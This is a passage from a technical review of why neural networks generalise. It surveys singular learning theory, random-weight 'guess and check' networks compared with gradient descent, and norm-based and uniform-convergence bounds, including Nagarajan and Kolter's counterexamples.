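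Methods with similar average errors can also produce different functions. The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in very wide networks, had an average error of 1.69% on the same task, but its functions accounted for only 65.8% of the trained networks.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of generalisation and that the optimiser has a second-order effect. That effect can still matter in practice. With the Adam optimiser, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although both are far below the 50% expected from guessing. According to the 2025 paper, gradient descent probably also makes feature learning possible, which may explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

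There is no general proof that gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. The informal argument is that if one function fills vastly more of the weight space than another, more starting points should lead to it. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that stochastic gradient descent with a suitable noise level would sample from the Bayesian posterior if the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every weight setting. In real networks the noise does not have this form.

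### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory gives a geometric account of why some functions fill more of the weight space than others. Sumio Watanabe developed it over several decades by connecting algebraic geometry with statistics, as Lin (2023) recounts in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*. Statistical learning theory is also abbreviated SLT, but its classical guarantees cover any distribution and a finite number of examples. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes singular learning theory as "a theory of Bayesian statistics", and its main theorems describe what happens as the number of examples grows without limit.

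Standard Bayesian approximations assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction from a single best weight setting. Neural networks break this assumption because some changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* compares the sets of best weights to rivers along the floor of a valley. These sets are singular where they cross or have a sharp point, which gives singular learning theory its name.

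Take two models with weights a and b between −1 and 1, both trained to output zero. The first computes abx and has a loss of (ab)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The second computes ax₁ + bx₂ and has a loss of a² + b², which is zero only when both weights are. (Both losses assume inputs of average squared size 1, uncorrelated in the second model.) The square of possible weights has an area of 4, and the areas with a loss below ε are:

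| ε | (ab)² below ε | a² + b² below ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.22 | 0.0003 | 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.032 | 0.000003 | 10,000 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0041 | 0.00000003 | 130,000 |

The second area is that of a circle, πε. The first is 4√ε · (1 + ln(1/√ε)), so it shrinks much more slowly. In general, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like

ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(k − 1),

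where λ is the learning coefficient. It is ½ for the first model and 1 for the second. The number k, called the multiplicity, is 2 for the first model because the two lines of best weights cross at the origin, and 1 for the second. For a model with d weights and a single best setting with upward curvature in every direction, λ is d/2. Redundant weights make it smaller, so λ acts like half of an effective number of weights.

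The learning coefficient matters because n examples rule out most weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The share of the weight space that survives is therefore about n^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors. The free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the data when averaged over the prior, is then

F ≈ nL + λ ln n − (k − 1) ln ln n,

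where L is the average training loss at the best weights. Regions with lower free energy hold more of the posterior. Suppose region B has a loss 0.001 lower than region A, but a learning coefficient higher by 10. With 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 10 and the extra complexity costs 92, so almost all of the posterior is in region A. Beyond about 117,000 examples, region B takes over. Such sudden changes, called phase transitions, are one of the theory's main applications.

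### What the learning coefficient leaves out

A low learning coefficient does not always mean a simple function. This is the central point of Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse, who also worked on the 2020 comparison with Bayesian sampling, argues that a learner's bias depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

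Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five weights. Skalse argues that this model would favour a complicated polynomial over the simplest one that fits, but the example does not quite work. With enough different inputs to determine the polynomial, each coefficient contributes ½, as ab does above, so every polynomial has a learning coefficient of 5/2. The logarithmic factors then favour polynomials with more zero coefficients.

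Other models do illustrate Skalse's point. The model (1 − θ²)x⁴ computes x⁴ at θ = 0 and the zero function at θ = ±1. The coefficient of x⁴ is within 0.0001 of 1 on an interval of θ of length 0.02, but within 0.0001 of 0 only on two intervals of total length 0.0002. The learning coefficient is ¼ for x⁴ and ½ for the zero function, so the theory correctly predicts a preference for x⁴, the more complicated function.

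Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, accepted the general point. He replied to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine nearly correct weights within a particular model, while Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function itself. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterised models *can* generalise, but is far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data. The theory largely reduces that problem to explaining why the networks' learning coefficients are low on such data. Some presentations claim more. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the summary of a talk, credits the theory with explaining why networks generalise.

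Skalse prefers to explain generalisation directly through the parameter-function map. Foré, in a comment on Skalse's post, replies that this is also a study of singular models and could count as part of singular learning theory. The two approaches overlap, since both measure how much of the weight space produces a given function. Direct sampling can show that simple functions occupy more of that space in a particular network, which the general theorems cannot show.

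A separate weakness is that the theory relies on unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theory is exact in that limit, but warns that with finite data its errors could be very large for networks with many weights. Some related results cover finite data. For example, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves a theorem about random weights that fit noiseless labels.

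Skalse does not object to applying Bayesian results to gradient descent, because the experiments found the two so similar. Another participant in the discussion thinks the difference matters much more than many people realise, noting that networks able to learn a general rule for modular addition sometimes memorise the examples instead. The results with noisy labels support this caution. Drawing the weights of real networks at random until the networks fit the data would avoid the Gaussian-process approximation and compare the two more directly.

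## Networks chosen at random instead of by gradient descent

To measure what gradient descent contributes, one can fit the same network without it. A method called guess and check draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones and uses no gradients, so any tendency to predict well on new examples must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

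The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well fill most of the volume. If it is true, networks found by guess and check will usually predict well, and so will networks found by any training method that doesn't strongly favour bad solutions. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that whether the hypothesis holds cannot depend on the network alone, because which functions predict well depends on the task. They see the hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions.

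### The cost of guessing

Guess and check works only on tiny training sets. A function that labelled images by coin flips would fit n two-class examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 guesses on average, 32 would take 4.3 billion, and 100 would take about 10³⁰.

Random networks that predict well take fewer guesses to find. Each new example shrinks the share of weight settings that fit the data. On average, the new share is the old share times the test accuracy of the random networks that fitted the earlier examples. At 50% accuracy the share halves each time, as with coin flips. At 83% it falls about tenfold for every 12 new examples, which is slower but still exponential.

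### Random networks on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that random networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and much more accurate than linear classifiers. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet can also fit the training images while misclassifying every test image, so good test accuracy was not inevitable.

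Chiang and colleagues also tested two gradient-free methods that can handle larger training sets. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other searches at random near the best weights found so far. The networks they found predicted about as well as those trained by gradient descent. The researchers acknowledge that this is not direct evidence about volume, because both methods improve the weights step by step.

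Their main comparison was only between networks with similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on the paper, they note that without this restriction gradient descent would do "much much better", because most of the guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the two methods' similar accuracy to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all fitting the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, which are smaller, gradient descent reached 96.3%.

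A network with large starting weights produces large outputs. Once it classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradient are close to zero, so training nearly stops while the decision boundary is still near some of the images. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number leaves every classification unchanged. The accuracy of guess and check was similar for all the weight scales Peleg and Hein tried.

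They then started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, to about the level that gradient descent reached from ordinary starting weights. Gradient descent therefore continues past an exact fit towards fits that predict better, and these also had larger margins. On this task, networks with about 96% accuracy fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

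### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets:

- **Wider networks:** Gradient descent became more accurate. Guess and check stayed about as accurate as before, apart from a slight improvement for narrow LeNets on CIFAR-10.
- **Deeper networks:** Guess and check became less accurate. Gradient descent either became less accurate too or stayed the same, depending on the architecture and the task.

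They concluded that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser and the harm from depth comes from the architecture. The number of guesses needed to fit the data supports this, because it rose with depth but hardly changed with width, as one would expect if the random networks' accuracy was constant across widths.

Chiang and colleagues reported that wider random networks predict better. They compared networks at equal loss, after dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' norms. Peleg and Hein argue that losses adjusted this way aren't comparable across widths. When they instead divided each network's output by the steepest slope they found in it on the data, wider random networks predicted worse at equal loss. The average accuracy over all random networks needs no such adjustment, and it barely changed with width.

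These experiments used at most 32 training images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They suspect that with enough data, random networks would benefit from depth as trained ones do, but testing this by guess and check would take too much computation.

### What changes with more data

Pakman and colleagues handled larger training sets by estimating the volumes without waiting for a random guess to fit the training data. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which takes a random walk through the weight settings, changing a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk favours combinations that are rare according to the current estimate. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimate is close to correct.

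They applied this to three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, which consists of clothing pictures. The advantage of gradient descent over random networks generally shrank as the training set grew.

This may explain why the evidence had seemed contradictory. Pakman and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes for larger training sets. In many of their tasks, the most common networks with low training loss predicted at least as well as carefully trained ones. In one example, however, this stopped being true once the networks were wide enough.

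More data narrows the gap in accuracy by eliminating functions that predict badly. A function that is wrong on 17% of images has about a 5% chance of fitting 16 random examples, but less than a 10⁻⁴⁸ chance of fitting 600. Both methods therefore choose from a better set of functions. Gradient descent may still favour some exact fits over others when the gap is small, but this preference has less effect on test error.

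Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that data had a similar effect on the regions around individual trained networks. They measured a region's size by how far the weights could move in random directions before the training loss exceeded a threshold. A network trained on all of MNIST also fits any 1% of it, and predicts much better than a network trained on that 1% alone. But when the loss was computed on only the 1%, the region around the better network was much smaller. As the dataset grew, the regions around the worse networks shrank faster, until the regions around the better networks were relatively large.

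Their measurements cover the region around one network at a time, but the volume hypothesis concerns all such regions together, and many small regions could have more total volume than one large one. They also found cases, on a modular arithmetic task and a task with points on a spiral, where networks trained on less data had smaller regions than networks trained on more.

### Why small explanations have many copies

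In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved that a random network that fits the data usually predicts well if a much smaller network could have produced all the labels. They call the small network the teacher and the large one the student.

For comparison, suppose a computer reads a random string of 1,000 bits as a program and ignores everything after the first end marker. A particular 20-bit program, including its marker, begins one string in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, while a particular 500-bit program begins one in 2⁵⁰⁰. All strings are equally likely, but more of them encode a given short program than a given long one, because the ignored bits can take any value.

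Spare hidden units in a network act like the ignored bits. Take a student with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, where every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and there are no bias terms. It has nine weights, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 settings. Suppose the teacher has one hidden unit. The student can copy it as follows:

1. One of the student's hidden units takes the teacher's two incoming weights and one output weight.
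2. The other two hidden units have output weights of zero, so they have no effect.
3. The four incoming weights of those two units can then take any values, which gives 3⁴ = 81 settings.

At least one setting in 243 therefore computes the teacher's function. Placing the copy in a different hidden unit gives more such settings. A function that needs all three hidden units gains no extra settings this way.

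The guarantee follows from the probability p that a single guess computes the teacher's function:

1. The teacher's function always fits the data, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p guesses on average.
2. One can imagine drawing the list of guesses before seeing the data. Guess and check then picks from roughly the first 1/p functions on the list, which form a finite class fixed in advance.
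3. A function with test error above ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such function on the list fits is at most about e^(−εn)/p.
4. About ln(1/p)/ε examples are therefore enough, plus a small term for the desired confidence.

For a teacher with two hidden units, ten inputs and the same three possible weights, these are the numbers of examples that guarantee a test error below 10% with 95% confidence:

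| Student's hidden units | Weights | Weights that must match | Examples, from counting all weight settings | Examples, for guess and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 120 | 12,100 | 1,430 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,020 | 121,000 | 11,300 |

Each added hidden unit has 11 weights, but only its output weight must be zero to switch the unit off. The number of examples needed still grows with width, though much more slowly than if every weight counted. In deeper networks, switching off a spare unit requires a zero weight on its connection to each teacher unit it feeds into. If every unit has its own scale factor, as with batch normalisation, setting that factor to zero is enough.

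When the teacher is small enough and there is enough data, the share of networks that predict badly, among those that fit the training data exactly, falls exponentially with the number of examples. A training method that predicts badly on such a task must therefore be biased towards a tiny part of the volume of exact fits. This proves a form of the volume hypothesis for these tasks.

Nobody knows whether real tasks have a small enough teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their formula to match the 25% test error of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The teacher could have only about 159,000 parameters with 2-bit weights, and it would have to label every image correctly.

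### Wrong labels and continuous weights

If some of the labels are wrong, the small network no longer fits the data. Harel, Hoza and colleagues solved this in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) by adding a second network that memorises which labels are wrong. The combined network fits all the labels and is still small enough to have many copies in a larger network.

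They proved that random networks then show tempered overfitting. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the error on new labels with the same noise approaches 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. This corresponds to a 10% error against the correct labels, the same as from copying the label of the nearest training example. The theorem covers networks with weights of 0 or 1, at least 16 layers and a width greater than about n^(3/4) for n examples.

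Counting copies is harder with continuous weights, because the chance of drawing exactly the right value is zero. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) therefore let each copied weight vary within a small interval around its target. They keep the spare ReLU units switched off with strongly negative biases, which leaves most of the other weights free. The near-copies then have positive volume in weight space.

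Their theorem covers ReLU networks with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the test error of a random network that fits noiseless data is, with high probability, at most

wdWD/n.

The letters mean:

- w and d are the width and depth of a small network that closely approximates the target.
- W and D are the width and depth of the large network with random weights.
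- n is the number of training examples.

An output counts as an error if it differs from the target by more than a chosen tolerance. The result depends only logarithmically on this tolerance and on the bound M on the weights.

If the small network has width 5 and depth 2, and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10, then wdWD is 100,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. The bound holds for every small network that approximates the target well enough, so the lowest value among them applies, and guess and check can be run without knowing which network gives it. The factor d appears because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones, so the weights of a deep network must be set more precisely. The factor can be much smaller for deep networks that suppress such changes.

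When m of the training labels are wrong, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, again up to constants and logarithms. This holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to change. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, m grows with n, so the bound stops improving. For a network of width 100, it is vacuous once 1% of the labels are wrong. Harel and colleagues have a much stronger result for independent noise, but only for binary weights.

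### Matrix factorisation without gradient descent

When gradient descent trains a product of matrices to fit a few measurements of an unknown matrix, it tends to find a product of low rank. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) asked whether guess and check, which draws weights at random until they fit the measurements, would do so too. They found opposite answers for wide and deep networks.

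As width grows, the predictions of guess and check become no better than those of a single random draw that ignores the data. When a matrix is the product of one column and one row, its entries satisfy W₁₁W₂₂ = W₁₂W₂₁, so any three of them determine the fourth if none is zero. A wide network with two factors adds up many such products with independent random weights. As the number of products grows, this relation disappears and the entries approach independent Gaussian variables, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix.

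As depth grows, the error of guess and check approaches zero, at least when the true matrix has rank one. Each random factor stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. If every factor doubled the ratio between the two largest singular values, ten factors would raise it about a thousandfold. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one, and almost all the products that fit the measurements are close to the true matrix.

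Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. Networks trained by gradient descent predicted well at every width and depth the researchers tried, though less well with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Their result on width, together with an earlier theorem about gradient descent on two linear factors, gives the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

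The result on width covers activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as linear units and tanh. It fixes how closely a guess must fit the measurements, so it leaves open whether a stricter requirement would help. But the result on depth covers only linear networks with Gaussian weights, rescaled so that their product always has the same norm.

### Why the results differ

The failure of wide factorisations does not contradict the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues, even though a small network can represent a low-rank matrix. The guarantee requires more examples as the student gets wider, and Alexander and colleagues kept the number of measurements fixed. A 5 × 5 matrix has only 25 independent measurements, so the number of examples could not have kept growing with the width.

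Wide random networks also classified digits far better than chance, unlike wide factorisations. The difference comes from the inputs and the activation function. In a factorisation, each column of the learned matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and these inputs are perpendicular. With tanh or linear units, a very wide random network's outputs on perpendicular inputs are independent. Two pictures of the digit 0 share many bright pixels, so the network's outputs on them remain correlated at any width, and fitting one picture helps to classify the other.

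Depth changes which functions are common among random networks, and whether this helps depends on the target. Deep linear products are close to rank one, which matched the matrices Alexander and colleagues used. But on Peleg and Hein's images, deeper random networks fitted the labels less often.

### How much of the bias belongs to the optimiser

On the 16 digits, random networks were 33 percentage points more accurate than chance, and gradient descent added another 13 or 14. By this measure, architecture accounts for about 70% of the improvement. But gradient descent removed nearly four-fifths of the errors that random networks made, which makes the optimiser look more important. The split also depends on the task. Very wide factorisations predict unseen measurements only when trained by gradient descent, whereas random weights are enough in very deep ones.

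The biases of the architecture and the optimiser are not independent either, because the path of gradient descent depends on how the weights map to functions. Guess and check measures the effect of the architecture alone, but no experiment can isolate the optimiser in the same way, because gradient descent needs an architecture to train. The clearest effect of the optimiser in these experiments is that networks trained by gradient descent improved with extra width on small sets of images, while random networks of the same widths hardly improved.

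## Uniform convergence over only the functions that training reaches

If gradient descent finds only some of the functions that a network can represent, the natural way to repair the classical theory is to restrict the hypothesis class to those functions. Training error would then have to be close to test error only for functions that training finds on real labels. The random-label experiments do not rule this out.

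Nobody can list the functions that gradient descent finds in a deep network, so researchers describe them by a property that training seems to produce, usually weights that are small relative to the margin.

### Norm-based bounds for deep networks

The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two inputs, so moving a deep ReLU network's input by a distance of 1 moves its output by at most P, the product of all the layers' spectral norms.

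Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that depends on P divided by the margin. Let γ be a threshold for the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. With high probability, for every network and every γ at once,

test error ≤ share of training examples with a gap below γ + C · rP/(γ√m),

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level. Here r is the typical norm of an input, and C grows as the weights move away from a reference network chosen in advance. The number of weights appears only inside a logarithm.

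Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by a simpler route. They add random noise to all the weights and use P to calculate how much noise the network can tolerate before its scores change by more than γ/4. The more noise it tolerates, the less precisely its weights have to be set, and the smaller the PAC-Bayes bound. For d layers of h units, their version has

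C = d√h · √(Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖₂²),

where ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the Euclidean norm of all the weights in layer i and ‖Wᵢ‖₂ is the layer's spectral norm. Each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so five layers of 1,024 units give a C of at least 358. The ratio rP/γ cannot be much below 1. With 50,000 examples, the bound is therefore at least about 1.6 even in the best case, before any constants or logarithms.

These bounds are more informative for comparing networks. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. P kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but P divided by the margin did not. The bound was also larger for random labels than for real ones, and larger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, an easier dataset.

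### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound that explains generalisation should fall as the training set grows, because test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that both spectral bounds can rise instead. They trained fully connected networks with five layers and a width of 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes, updating the weights after every example. Each run stopped when 99% of the training examples had a gap of at least 10 between the correct score and the next highest. The table gives the rates they measured and what these imply for a 256-fold increase in data, from 128 examples to 32,768:

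| Quantity | Rate | With 256 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | m^(−0.43) | 11 times smaller |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | at least m^0.4 | at least 9 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | m | 256 times larger |
| Both bounds | at least m^0.68 | at least 43 times larger |

The norms grow faster than the √m in the denominator, so the bounds grow with m. Bounds based on parameter count are also vacuous, but they fall as 1/√m.

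Measuring distance from some other fixed point would not help. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate datasets, the distance between the trained networks also grew with m. The bounds scaled better with larger batches, so the rates in the table do not hold in every setting. Still, the test error in these runs fell, and the bounds did not reflect the decrease.

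### A linear counterexample

One could hope that a better description of the learned functions would fix this. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which no description can, even one that fits the learner's outputs exactly. This version has 1,000 training examples:

1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a million noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
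2. The signal part of the input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√1000. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance 0.000032, so the noise part has a squared length of about 32. It carries no information about the label.
3. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.
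4. The signal parts all add up in the same direction. The noise parts are almost perpendicular to one another, so the weights keep a nearly separate record of each.

The signed score of each example has a contribution from the signal and another from the noise:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | random, typically about 1 in size | about 4 |
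| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier classifies every training example correctly and misclassifies about 0.004% of new examples. But it misclassifies every example in the noise-negated dataset, which is the training set with the sign of every noise coordinate reversed and the signals and labels unchanged. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

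Nagarajan and Kolter then defined the tightest bound that uniform convergence could give for a particular learner. They allow a share δ of all possible datasets to be set aside as unlucky, and the class contains only the functions that the learner finds on the remaining datasets. The bound is the largest absolute difference between training and test error across all pairs of a function in this class and a remaining dataset. These pairs include functions matched with datasets that did not produce them, because uniform convergence requires a class that is fixed before the data are drawn.

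Suppose δ is at most 1/4. Setting aside a quarter of the datasets breaks up at most half of the pairs of original and noise-negated datasets, so at least half of all datasets remain along with their noise-negated versions. For almost all of these, the learned classifier has a test error below some small ε but an error of 1 on the noise-negated dataset. The two errors differ by more than 1 − ε, so the bound also exceeds 1 − ε. In this example, the bound is above 0.9999.

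The usual margin bound also fails here. The norm of the weights is about 6√m, so the normalised margin is about 6/√m, and the earlier formula 2r/(γ√m) gives about 1.9 for any number of examples.

### Two spheres

Because the linear example has coordinates that are pure noise and a learner that takes a single step, Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. The task was to classify 1,000-dimensional inputs by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on m examples, with m ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√m.

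The bad dataset is made by moving each training input straight across to the other sphere and swapping its label. It has the same distribution as the original dataset, but the trained network misclassified every point in it. The decision boundary bends around each training input far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. In 1,000 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall in these small regions, so the bends hardly affect test error. This result is experimental rather than proved, because nobody has a formula for the trained network.

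Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny, data-specific fluctuations.

### What the counterexample leaves open

In the counterexample, the learned function has a low test error but a high error on a particular dataset that it wasn't trained on. A guarantee only needs to exclude the opposite case, a low training error with a high test error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to such one-sided bounds. However, they argue that existing techniques bound the difference in both directions, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their example.

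*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) points out that no such counterexample to one-sided bounds is possible. If a learner almost always predicts well, we can exclude the datasets on which it doesn't, and every function left in the class has low test error. But this doesn't explain why the learner predicts well, because the argument assumes that it does. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) repeats the point that the counterexample concerns functions with high training error.

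The result also covers only training without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. That would not explain why networks trained without such regularisation predict far better than chance.

### Bounding a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned function, which they call a surrogate. The generalisation gap of the learned function is the sum of three terms:

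- its test error minus the surrogate's test error
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap
- the surrogate's training error minus the learned function's training error.

Uniform convergence is needed only for the surrogate's own generalisation gap. In linear regression with noisy labels, their surrogate is the smallest-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, they proved that uniform convergence fails for the fits to noisy labels but holds for the surrogates. They first claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, then corrected the error. For a variant of Nagarajan and Kolter's example, they construct the surrogate by averaging over classifiers retrained on partly redrawn data.

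In the linear counterexample, setting the classifier's noise weights to zero gives a simple surrogate. Only a few weights remain, so classical bounds work for the surrogate, and its test error is only 0.004 percentage points lower than the original classifier's. This difference cannot be derived from uniform convergence and is instead calculated directly from the known distribution of the noise. In a trained deep network, nobody knows which part of the function to remove or how much removing it would change the test error.

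### Counting only exact fits

Zhou and colleagues kept the learned function and narrowed the class in a different way. They studied linear regression with a fixed number of signal coordinates and a number of "junk" coordinates that tends to infinity. The squared error of the smallest-norm fit approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest error possible, as the number of examples grows.

Neither of the obvious classes explains this. The largest difference between training and test error grows without limit over all weight vectors whose norm is at most that of the smallest-norm fit. Over only the functions that the learner finds, it is still at least 3σ², again because of a reversed dataset. Reversing the signs of the junk coordinates makes the learned function predict the opposite of each label's noise, so its squared error is 4σ² on that dataset, while its test error is σ².

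Requiring each function to fit the dataset exactly removes the problem, because a function with an error of 4σ² on a dataset is then excluded for that dataset. Zhou and colleagues proved that, among exact fits whose norm is at most 1.1 times the smallest, the worst test error approaches 1.21σ². This guarantee needs both the small norm and the exact fit. The classical theory of noiseless learning also usually considers only functions with zero training error.

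An older bound has the right form, but it isn't precise enough to show that the test error of an exact fit approaches σ². That requires a factor of exactly 1, and the factor proven for the older bound is 200,000 times the cube of log m.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, achieved this for linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. Their result limits the test error of every exact fit with norm at most B to about

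B²T/m,

where T is the total variance of the inputs, after one sets aside a few important directions. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, with 1,000 examples, the million tail directions have a total variance of 10. If σ² is 1 and the true weights have norm 1, the smallest-norm fit has a norm of at most about 11. The formula then gives 1.21, close to the lowest possible error of 1. The full theorem multiplies this by factors that approach 1 only with much more data.

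Uniform convergence can therefore explain benign overfitting, at least for linear models with Gaussian inputs. The explanation also covers solutions whose norm is only close to the smallest, which matters because real training rarely finds the exact minimum.

### Later bounds for networks

No comparable result exists for deep networks trained in practice. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes bounds based on weight or spectral norms as vacuous at practical scale, although researchers continue to refine them, as in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026).

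In *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a bound that on average came within 22% of the true test error on MNIST. But they construct the weights directly instead of training them, and their construction needs at least as many input coordinates as training examples.

Another approach lets the function class depend on the training data. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) reviews this work, and *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* uses the path the weights take during training. A data-dependent class need not include functions learned from a noise-negated version of the dataset, so the counterexample doesn't directly apply. The survey credits Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that every bound over a fixed class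 is vacuous in deep learning, but their theorem covers only particular examples and two-sided bounds.

### Whether the measures track test error

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if the quantity inside it rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three choices for each of seven settings, including depth, width, dropout and step size. They trained all the networks to about the same loss. These are some of the rank correlations they found:

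| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every route from input to output) | 0.37 |
| Inverse of the margin, without normalisation | 0.12 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 |

The spectral bound thus tended to be higher for networks that generalised better, partly because more dropout usually shrank the generalisation gap but increased the norms. Sharpness predicted generalisation best here, but it predicted poorly among the newer and larger models that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested in 2023.

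Averages over many settings can also hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) used over 1.6 million pairs of experiments to judge 24 measures by their worst performance when one setting changed. For every measure, there was at least one kind of change where it always wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, which suggests that the growth Nagarajan and Kolter found depends on how the network is trained.

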